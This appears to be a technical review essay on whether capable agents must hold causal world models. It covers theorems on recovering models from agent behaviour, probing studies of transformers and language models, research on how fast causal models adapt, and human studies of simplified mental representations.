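### Decisions that change the environment

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To assess the patients' risks correctly without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. But the theorem covers only the assessment, not the decision to prescribe a drug, because that decision changes the patient's condition, which affects the score.

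This excludes most of what agents do. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which affects what lanes are free, and so the traffic and how other people drive.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that agents that can adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model, even when their actions affect the environment. Their algorithm recovers this model by querying optimal policies, and it can use causal facts the observer already knows. They test it with single agents and with several agents that share an environment. They also identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full model, from which an observer can derive the best policies for the other agents. They apply their results to sequences of decisions in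 environments that the agent only partly observes.

This removes the most restrictive assumption about the task. The agent still has to cope with a very wide range of interventions, which is a severe demand.

### Goals with many steps

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Their agent receives a goal, observes the full state and chooses actions. The environment has a finite number of states, its rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and a goal can also include alternatives. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault.

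The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its probability of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. If the best policy would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of at most 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

The proof uses goals that force the agent to reveal what it expects. Suppose that tapping a stuck valve frees it with probability 0.7, and the valve always sticks again afterwards. The observer gives the agent ten taps and a choice between two goals, freeing the valve at most r times or freeing it more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them.

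| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r successes | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than r |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than r |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most r |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most r |

The observer raises r and sees the agent switch at 7, which suggests a probability of about 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because choosing the wrong side would reduce its chance of success by far more than a tenth. With more taps, the observer can estimate the probability more precisely.

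Richens and colleagues prove that if the failure rate is at most δ for all goals of depth up to n, the policy determines every transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 11, this is √(0.5 / 9), or about 0.24. The table compares it with other cases.

| Transition probability | Failure rate | n = 11 | n = 101 | n = 1,001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
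| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 1,001 steps, its behavior still reveals a probability of 0.5 to within 0.07. So even an agent that usually fails at such long goals must have accurate knowledge.

The error limit is less useful for rare events. At n = 101, the limit for a transition with probability 0.01 is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might not know that the transition can happen. To guarantee an estimate between 0.009 and 0.011, the agent would have to handle goals with about 22,000 steps. Yet a rare event, such as a burst pipe, may be the part of the model that the owner cares about most.

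Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to only a few states. They trained agents on records of random behaviour and gave some agents longer records than others. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so none met the theorem's condition. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. It was roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04. This suggests that the conclusion can hold even when agents fail completely on some goals, at least in an environment small enough to check.

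### Agents with only immediate goals

The theorem yields nothing for goals of depth 1, which concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better, because even if an agent is optimal for every such goal, an observer can't narrow down any transition probability from its policy.

Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. If tapping a stuck valve frees it with probability 0.6 and heating frees it with probability 0.5, the agent taps. It would also tap if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01. An observer can tell from the agent's choice which probability is higher, but either one, taken alone, could still be anything from 0 to 1.

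The agent that guessed the state of sensor 6 also made only one immediate decision, but its guesses revealed a chain of probabilities because the engineer's mixtures let the observer compare an unknown probability with a known one, q. In the valve example, the observer compares the unknown probability with a known count, r out of ten. Immediate goals in an unchanging environment don't allow such a comparison. An agent with only such goals, like the alarm rule for sensor 10, can be optimal without a world model.

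### New goals and changed environments

Richens and colleagues show that coping with changes to the environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. An agent that can pursue any goal in its environment may therefore still not understand that environment completely.

Suppose the agent controls the pump, and all ten sensors respond within one time step. To plan for any goal, such as getting sensors 4 and 5 on together, the agent only needs the probability of each pattern of readings after each action. The true chain and the reversed chain can give the same probabilities for these patterns, so the agent doesn't need to know which way the arrows run. But the two chains give different predictions for what happens when the engineer jams sensor 5, so an agent that was perfect at every goal could then predict the readings badly.

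The transition probabilities contain some causal information, because they predict the effects of the agent's own actions. If the agent could jam each sensor itself, the probabilities would also determine the direction of the arrows. They lack information about interventions that the agent can't carry out.

The theorem about goals recovers a table of transitions, not a graph, so it doesn't show that a capable agent needs a causal network. With ten on/off sensors and two actions, a full table contains about 2.1 million numbers. A short causal network might generate all of them, but so might other short programs.

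### Random choices, partial views and memory

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* removes both assumptions. For agents that act at random, its result requires a failure rate below one half. This condition makes sense because an agent that chooses between "at most r" and "more than r" by tossing a coin succeeds half the time without knowing anything about the valve.

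Randomness also makes the recovered model less accurate. For a transition probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the error limit is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for an agent that never acts at random. But the limit still shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper, so an agent can't avoid learning about its environment by acting randomly.

The same paper reduces the range of goals the agent must handle. A goal such as "at most seven successes in ten taps" can be met by any of hundreds of sequences of successes and failures. The new proof needs only goals with two alternative sequences, and with these goals the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

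In all these results, someone tells the agent its goal or how its environment has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that knows its goal but has to discover for itself which environment it is in. Suppose two pipes look identical, but valve A stops the leak in one and valve B stops it in the other. If the agent tests the pipe and later has to choose a valve, it can't tell from its current view which pipe this is, so it has to remember the test result.

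Yamin and colleagues prove a lower limit on how different the agent's memories must be in the two environments:

difference ≥ 1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = loss / (chance of reaching the choice × discount × gap)

The difference is 0 if the agent's memories have the same distribution in both environments and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. The loss is how far the agent falls short of the best policy. The discount reduces the value of later rewards, and the gap is how much better the right valves are than the wrong ones. If the agent always reaches the choice, with a discount of 0.9, a gap of 1 and a loss of 0.09 for each pipe, then each η is 0.1 and the difference is at least 0.8. An observer who saw only the agent's memory could then identify the pipe at least 90% of the time.

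A single bit is enough to meet this requirement. If the same valve stopped the leak in both pipes, the agent wouldn't need even that bit. This result is more relevant than the others to an agent with little memory, because it concerns what the agent must store. The agent must store a distinction between situations that call for different actions, which can take far less memory than a causal network.

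A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues does recover local transition probabilities from memory, but it requires a much stronger assumption. The memory must be good enough to estimate the value of every action for a set of extra goals that reward particular next states. Those values are averages over the next state, so the assumption already supplies most of the information the theorem recovers.

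### What recovery from behaviour leaves open

Richens and colleagues use "bounded" to mean that an agent's failures are limited. The agent can still use any amount of time and memory. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality is almost the reverse, because it means doing as well as any program can on a fixed machine.

The theorems therefore can't show that one way of storing knowledge is better than another. To guess the state of sensor 6 perfectly without seeing any sensors, one agent could store the 11 numbers of the chain. Another could store 1,048,576 probabilities, one for each combination of local interventions, and average them when the engineer mixes interventions. Both agents make the same guesses, so an observer recovers the same network from both.

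A memory limit rules out the large lookup table. If a small agent copes with a million interventions, it must be exploiting some regularity in them. This is the best support these theorems give for compact models, but it depends mostly on the memory limit. The small agent could still use a formula or a compact program without separate parts for the sensors.

In a large, complex environment, an agent with little time may be unable to keep its failure rate low for every deep goal or under every intervention. If it can't, the theorems don't apply to it. Such an agent could still be very good at the few hundred tasks it meets in practice, while knowing much less about its environment than an agent covered by the theorems must.

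Levine also stresses that the theorem about interventions doesn't establish whether the agent represents the model internally, or how. Training or evolution could have shaped the agent's policy to fit its environment without the agent using a model of it.

Some of the recovered model also depends on what the observer already knows about the agent's goal. In the guessing task, the observer knew that correct guesses of "on" and "off" were worth the same. If a correct "on" were worth twice as much, the same switch at q = 0.556 would imply a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.9. Levine notes that an observer cannot recover both a goal and a model from behaviour without further assumptions, because many pairs fit the same behaviour.

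The observer also supplies the list of variables. Someone who divided the pipe into different parts would recover a different graph, and the agent itself might not divide it into parts at all. The procedure for recovering a causal network assumes that the observer can get unlimited exact answers from the agent. Levine lists as an open problem how many queries an observer would need if each returned only a single, possibly random, action.

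The theorems still rule out an agent that can handle every deep goal, or every intervention, with a policy that carries no information about how its environment works. Learning a policy that handles all of these is at least as hard as learning the corresponding model, so going without an explicit model doesn't make learning easier. But an agent might still go without one to save time or memory when it acts.

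### The world as its own model

In *Intelligence without representation*, Brooks proposed that intelligent behaviour can emerge from continual loops between sensing and acting. Part of his argument was that such an agent has less to store and update. A robot that can look at a chair doesn't need to keep a record of the chair's position. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the success of later model-free agents has largely supported his view.

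The necessity theorems mainly concern agents that perform well without a chance to practise, so they conflict with Brooks less than they seem to. In the goal-based theorem, the agent has to achieve each new goal at the first attempt. Richens and Everitt are also mainly interested in agents that adapt without retraining, but an agent that practises after each change can meet their theorem's conditions too. The theorem starts from the policy the agent ends up with in each changed environment and doesn't specify how the agent found it. If the agent did practise, an observer would recover the causal network from all the adapted policies together, and some of the information in those policies would have come from the changed environments. The agent needn't have held the whole model at any one time. Brooks could reasonably describe this as using the world as its own model.

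Whether practice is good enough depends on how much the agent loses from its mistakes. Suppose the engineer changes the pipe once every 1,000 decisions, and an agent without a model makes five wrong decisions before it adjusts. If each mistake loses 1 point, its average regret is 0.005 points per decision. An agent that has a causal network and is told about each change could avoid those mistakes, but Brooks's approach is better if storing and updating the network takes effort worth more than 0.005 points per decision. If the first mistake after each change bursts the pipe and loses 10,000 points, the agent without a model loses more than 10 points per decision on average, and almost any usable model would be worth the effort.

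Even then, the agent might need only a small part of the network. It could keep a model of the few actions that can burst the pipe, so that it never has to learn about them by trial and error. It could read everything else from the sensors.

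## Checking the claim against trained networks and people

Theorems about capable agents describe what an observer could recover from their behaviour, but not what real systems store. To learn what they store, we have to examine systems that already succeed. The best evidence for the claim would be a successful system that holds a compact causal model, uses it, and does worse without it.

Researchers usually test what information a neural network contains by fitting a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers the network computes while processing an input. The weights are chosen to make the sum match some quantity in the world as closely as possible. Researchers report the match as R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

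Even a perfect match doesn't show that the network uses the quantity. Suppose a network stores only the reading of sensor 5, as 1 or 0. The probability that sensor 6 is on is 0.1 + 0.8 × that reading, so a probe can recover the probability perfectly even if the network never computes it. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) therefore recommends changing the network's internal numbers and checking that its predictions change as intended, without corrupting anything unrelated.

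Such a test shows whether a network uses a representation, but not whether the representation is causal. To show that it is causal, a study must also test whether the network can predict what happens when someone changes the world. Few studies test both.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. To test whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, they trained it a little more on related tasks and looked at how it generalised.

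They first gave it 1% of the true gravitational forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas left out distance. A comparison method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

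Networks trained on the board game Othello gave a similar result. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on records of games, and each network's preferred next move was legal about 90% of the time. When they trained networks to report the board, the answers often contained errors that left the set of legal moves unchanged. The networks kept the distinctions their task rewarded, much as a value-equivalent model does. But networks that relied less on the true board did worse on new tasks about it, such as judging which player had more pieces.

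That comparison covers only a few networks, and their designs differ in other ways too. The method also requires researchers to name the world model they are looking for, so it can't identify an unfamiliar one.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to the way positions were fed to the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary coordinates, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions they gave the network.

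| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse | Prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

The network computed forces, as Newton did, when it was given two positions, and fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, when it was given a hundred. This partly supports the claim, because a tight limit on memory led the network to use the mechanism. But the ellipse gave better predictions, since fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise. An agent that only has to predict orbits, and has enough memory, would do better to fit an ellipse than to compute forces.

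Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. They also used only probes, so they didn't show that either network relied on the quantities they found.

Sometimes the data can't reveal the mechanism. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) shows that even an endless, noiseless recording of a motion can fit two laws, one in which attraction falls with the square of distance and one in which it grows in proportion to distance. For a planet on a circular orbit at distance 1, both laws give a force of 1. If we start the planet at distance 2 instead, the first law gives 0.25 and the second gives 2. Like the true chain and the reversed one, the two laws agree on the circular orbit until someone intervenes. This problem doesn't explain Vafa and colleagues' result, however, because their recordings included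 elliptical orbits, which distinguish the two laws.

### Beliefs about hidden states

Transformers look better when the task is to track a hidden state. In a hidden Markov process, an observer sees only signals that depend on an underlying state. Suppose a pump is either running or stalled, and stays in the same state from one step to the next with probability 0.9. A sensor is on with probability 0.8 if the pump is running and 0.3 if it has stalled. An agent that starts out considering both states equally likely and sees "on" should believe the pump is running with probability 0.4 / 0.55, or about 0.73. By the next step this falls to 0.68, so the chance of another "on" is 0.64.

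The agent's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the hidden states, and an ideal predictor that knows the process needs nothing else from the past. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested whether a transformer computes belief states when trained to predict signals from a process with three hidden states. The possible belief states for this process form a fractal, and a linear probe found nearly the same pattern in the network's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explained how attention, the operation that moves information between positions in the input, builds these patterns.

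These networks had trained on the process they were predicting. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary language models instead. The researchers gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of which they had designed for the study. The best probes for each model and process recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes for shuffled or random beliefs found almost nothing. Predictions stayed about as good when the researchers put the correct belief state into the part of the network the probe had identified, but got much worse when they put in an unrelated one.

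This is good evidence that the networks use these beliefs, at least for processes they predict well, which are the ones Balcells and colleagues selected. But the networks don't use them fully. Typical predictions from one model, Qwen3.5-9B, were only as accurate as those of a simple method that predicts from the last three to five letters, even though the model's internal numbers usually contained enough information to do better.

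The hidden state is harder to isolate in text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) put an eight-state process into realistic documents and trained a network on them. The network's beliefs were a noisier version of the ideal observer's. A control network that had not learned how the states were arranged could also estimate the current state once a document had stayed in it long enough. A probe that identifies the current state is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned how the states change.

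None of these tests changes the process that generates the signals. A network could track the pump's condition perfectly and still be unable to predict what would happen if an engineer jammed the sensor.

### Separate beliefs about separate parts

The claim also requires compactness. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on five parallel processes, whose outputs were merged into a single symbol at each step. An observer can keep one joint belief about all five processes, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, or a separate belief about each, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. The networks could have represented the joint belief, but 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their internal activations.

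The networks initially represented the five processes separately, even when this made their predictions worse. Shai and colleagues replaced some symbols at random, which links the beliefs about the five processes because a random symbol is uninformative about all of them. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was heavy, they later used more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy. This tendency toward a compact approximation, which nobody programmed in, is close to what Goertzel recommends.

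*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to processes that influence one another. In one experiment, each simulated agent passed its output to the next, as in the game of telephone.

| Agents | Numbers for separate beliefs | Numbers for one joint belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 16 | 80 |
| 3 | 24 | 728 |
| 4 | 32 | 6,560 |
| 5 | 40 | 59,048 |

With three or more agents, the networks' internal numbers varied along as many dimensions as separate beliefs about each agent would, give or take one. Ehrlich and colleagues also tested, with two agents, whether a network used its beliefs. They replaced its belief about one agent with the belief a different history would have produced, and its predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct ones for the new belief. The method didn't work for every process they tried.

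They also found that an agent can need more memory when it ignores part of what it sees. For another pair of interacting agents, an observer who sees both needs 8 numbers, but an observer who sees only one needs about 22. Leaving out one agent makes the remaining beliefs harder to separate, whereas leaving six sensors out of the pipe made the chain smaller. The trained networks also used more dimensions when one agent was left out.

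Separate parts in a network needn't match separate mechanisms in the world. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint process of two signals can be written as two agents in a feedback loop, but they leave open which of several possible divisions a network will tend to learn. The reversed chain also divides the pipe into neat parts.

### Models that networks hold but may not use

Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for separate parts in ten ordinary language models. The documents they used switched between English and German every three sentences and changed topic every four. Probes could recover how long ago each switch had happened, though much less accurately for topic. Removing the part of the network's activity associated with time since the last language switch reduced the probes' advantage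 over chance by 84% for language, but only 2.8% for topic.

They then shifted the language timer from one sentence to two. Similar shifts had changed a probe's reading in 94% of cases, but this one affected the models' predictions of the next text no more consistently than shifting the topic timer did. The models' predictions depended on their position in the language schedule, so the models encoded that position somehow, but perhaps not in the representation the probe found.

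Whether a language model uses a representation it has formed can also depend on the prompt. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, placed the names of fruits on a grid and showed language models a random walk from fruit to fruit. The task was to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. The models did better after seeing up to 32 worked examples from grids with the fruits in different places. Probes recovered the layout equally well with or without the examples, but erasing it hurt performance more when the examples were there.

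This experiment comes closer than the others to meeting the whole standard. The layout is a small model of where each move leads, the network uses it, and performance falls when researchers remove it. But the map covers only about sixteen places, and nobody tested whether the network could predict the effect of changing it.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) tested whether a language model learns such a map or just repeats steps it has seen. The researchers copied internal activity from a prompt based on one graph into a prompt based on another. The model then favoured steps that fitted the first graph, including some that never appeared in the second prompt. It can't have been repeating those steps from the second prompt, but the copied activity might have carried individual steps as well as a map.

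### Whether causal models adapt faster

In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a practical reason to prefer causal models. If an intervention changes one mechanism, a model whose arrows correctly run from cause to effect has to relearn only that mechanism, so it should adapt from fewer examples than a model with the wrong arrows. They suggested that a learner could use this difference in adaptation speed to find the direction of an arrow.

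In the earlier example of two sensors, sensor 1 is on 20% of the time and sensor 2 copies it with probability 0.9. If sensor 1 starts being on 50% of the time, one number in the true model has to change, compared with all three in the reversed model.

Le Priol and Bengio (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, tested the idea mathematically. They showed that the distance a model's parameters must move after an intervention is a good guide to how fast the model adapts. The model with the true causal direction has a large advantage when the intervention changes the cause, but the reversed model is sometimes faster when it changes the effect, which refutes the general conjecture.

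The two sensors can illustrate both results. The table gives the sum of the squared changes in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)).

| What changes | True direction | Reversed direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor 1 is on 50% of the time instead of 20% | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Sensor 2 breaks and is on 26% of the time, whatever sensor 1 does | 11.8 | 9.7 |

In the second case, the true model must change both numbers that describe the link. The reversed model must also change two numbers, but by smaller amounts.

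Later work supports a narrower version of the claim. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) found that causal models adapted slightly faster than other models with separate parts, and that most of the changes were in the parts the intervention had affected. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) describes one kind of change for which a causal model and its reverse adapt equally fast, and others for which the causal model needs to change less. An agent can therefore expect to need fewer examples with a causal model if its world mostly changes at the causes, but it may not if downstream parts often change.

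### How people simplify

We can also check the claim against people, who plan well with limited attention and memory. Mark Ho and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked participants to find routes through mazes with several obstacles. In their theory, a person chooses which obstacles to think about by weighing the quality of the resulting plan against the effort of keeping more obstacles in mind, and so leaves out an obstacle far from any sensible route.

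Participants were more aware of the obstacles they should include according to the theory, and remembered them better. This is good evidence that people simplify according to their goals, but it isn't evidence that they follow the theory's calculation, which would take more work than planning with the full maze. With seven obstacles, there are 2⁷ = 128 simplified mazes to compare. Because a different goal would make different obstacles relevant, the results fit value equivalence at least as well as a general-purpose causal network.

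David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo (2024) studied causal models more directly in *Building compressed causal models of the world*. Their theory predicts that people prefer a simpler causal model unless the missing detail would help with a decision they expect to make. For example, if two makes of valve stop leaks equally well, "closing the valve stops the leak" leaves out the make without losing anything a plumber needs. If one make also bursts under high pressure, a plumber choosing between them needs a model that distinguishes the two.

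Six studies with more than 2,000 participants supported the prediction. But they measured which causal models people prefer, and someone may prefer a simple diagram without storing one or using it to act. Neither research programme removed people's causal models to see whether they did worse without them.

Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue that people think causally because doing so suits their environment, limits and goals. People can act, so they can learn by intervening. Most everyday events have one or a few causes when described at the right level, so "the cat knocked the vase off the shelf" is usually more useful than an account of cracks spreading through the glaze. Limited attention is another reason to focus on a few causes at a time.

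This supports small causal models, but not one large network of the world. Lange and Kording describe people as building new models on the spot, at whatever level of detail the problem needs. They also say that causal relations are only part of what people know, that some causes run in both directions, and that standard causal networks make it awkward to apply knowledge about cups to bowls. Goertzel's hypothesis that approximate causal networks explain most human perception and action would need a looser kind of network than the one defined here.

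Their paper presents an argument but no experiment, and an advantage for a trait is easy to find after the fact. The argument also implies that the advantage depends on the niche. They point out that many organisms thrive with little ability to reason from an internal model, and that people sometimes see causes that aren't there.

### Causal graphs that nobody wrote

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 5.5 is a large language model, so its abilities come from training a neural network and not from a causal graph that someone wrote down. Designers can therefore make a capable general system without building in such a graph.

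Training can teach some physics too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, adapted six video models to predict how an object hanging from a ceiling moves during an earthquake. The training never rewarded obeying a physical law. When the object started from an unfamiliar angle of 60 degrees, five of the six models followed the true motion after seeing two seconds of it, but only one could do so from a single frame. Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *NewtPhys*, found weaker results when they tested 56 vision-language models, including two leading closed ones. The models did reasonably well on common-sense questions but struggled with Newtonian physics.

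Built-in structure can still help with interventions. In *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, Wang and Priye (2026) fixed some general physical structure in advance and let the model learn the rest. The model predicted the results of new interventions 2 to 17 times better than a simpler linear model. But when nobody had specified how an intervention was linked to the model's parameters, its errors were at least 7 times larger than on familiar cases, and sometimes a billion times larger. Models that included the missing link succeeded. So the designer still has to anticipate which parts of the world might change.

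Lange and Kording stress that more passive data can't replace causal knowledge, so a system without a built-in causal graph needs to experiment or learn from someone else's experiments. Language models are trained on descriptions of many experiments, and some also take actions and receive the results, so they may still encode causal knowledge without a built-in graph.

We don't yet know what form that knowledge takes in the strongest systems. Balcells and colleagues looked inside models with up to 9 billion parameters, and Zhang and Marin-Llobet looked inside models with up to 14 billion, but both studied only a few simple hidden variables. A larger network might contain one causal model, thousands of small ones that it assembles as needed, or a collection of shortcuts like those Vafa and colleagues found.

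These experiments also show compactness only in the model's current belief. A 9-billion-parameter model can summarise a long history in a few probabilities, which saves working memory, but it needs its stored parameters to update those probabilities. For an agent short of storage, the space those parameters take up matters too. A probe can measure how compact the current belief is, but it can't show whether the rules for updating it would fit in a few hundred bits or are spread across the whole network.
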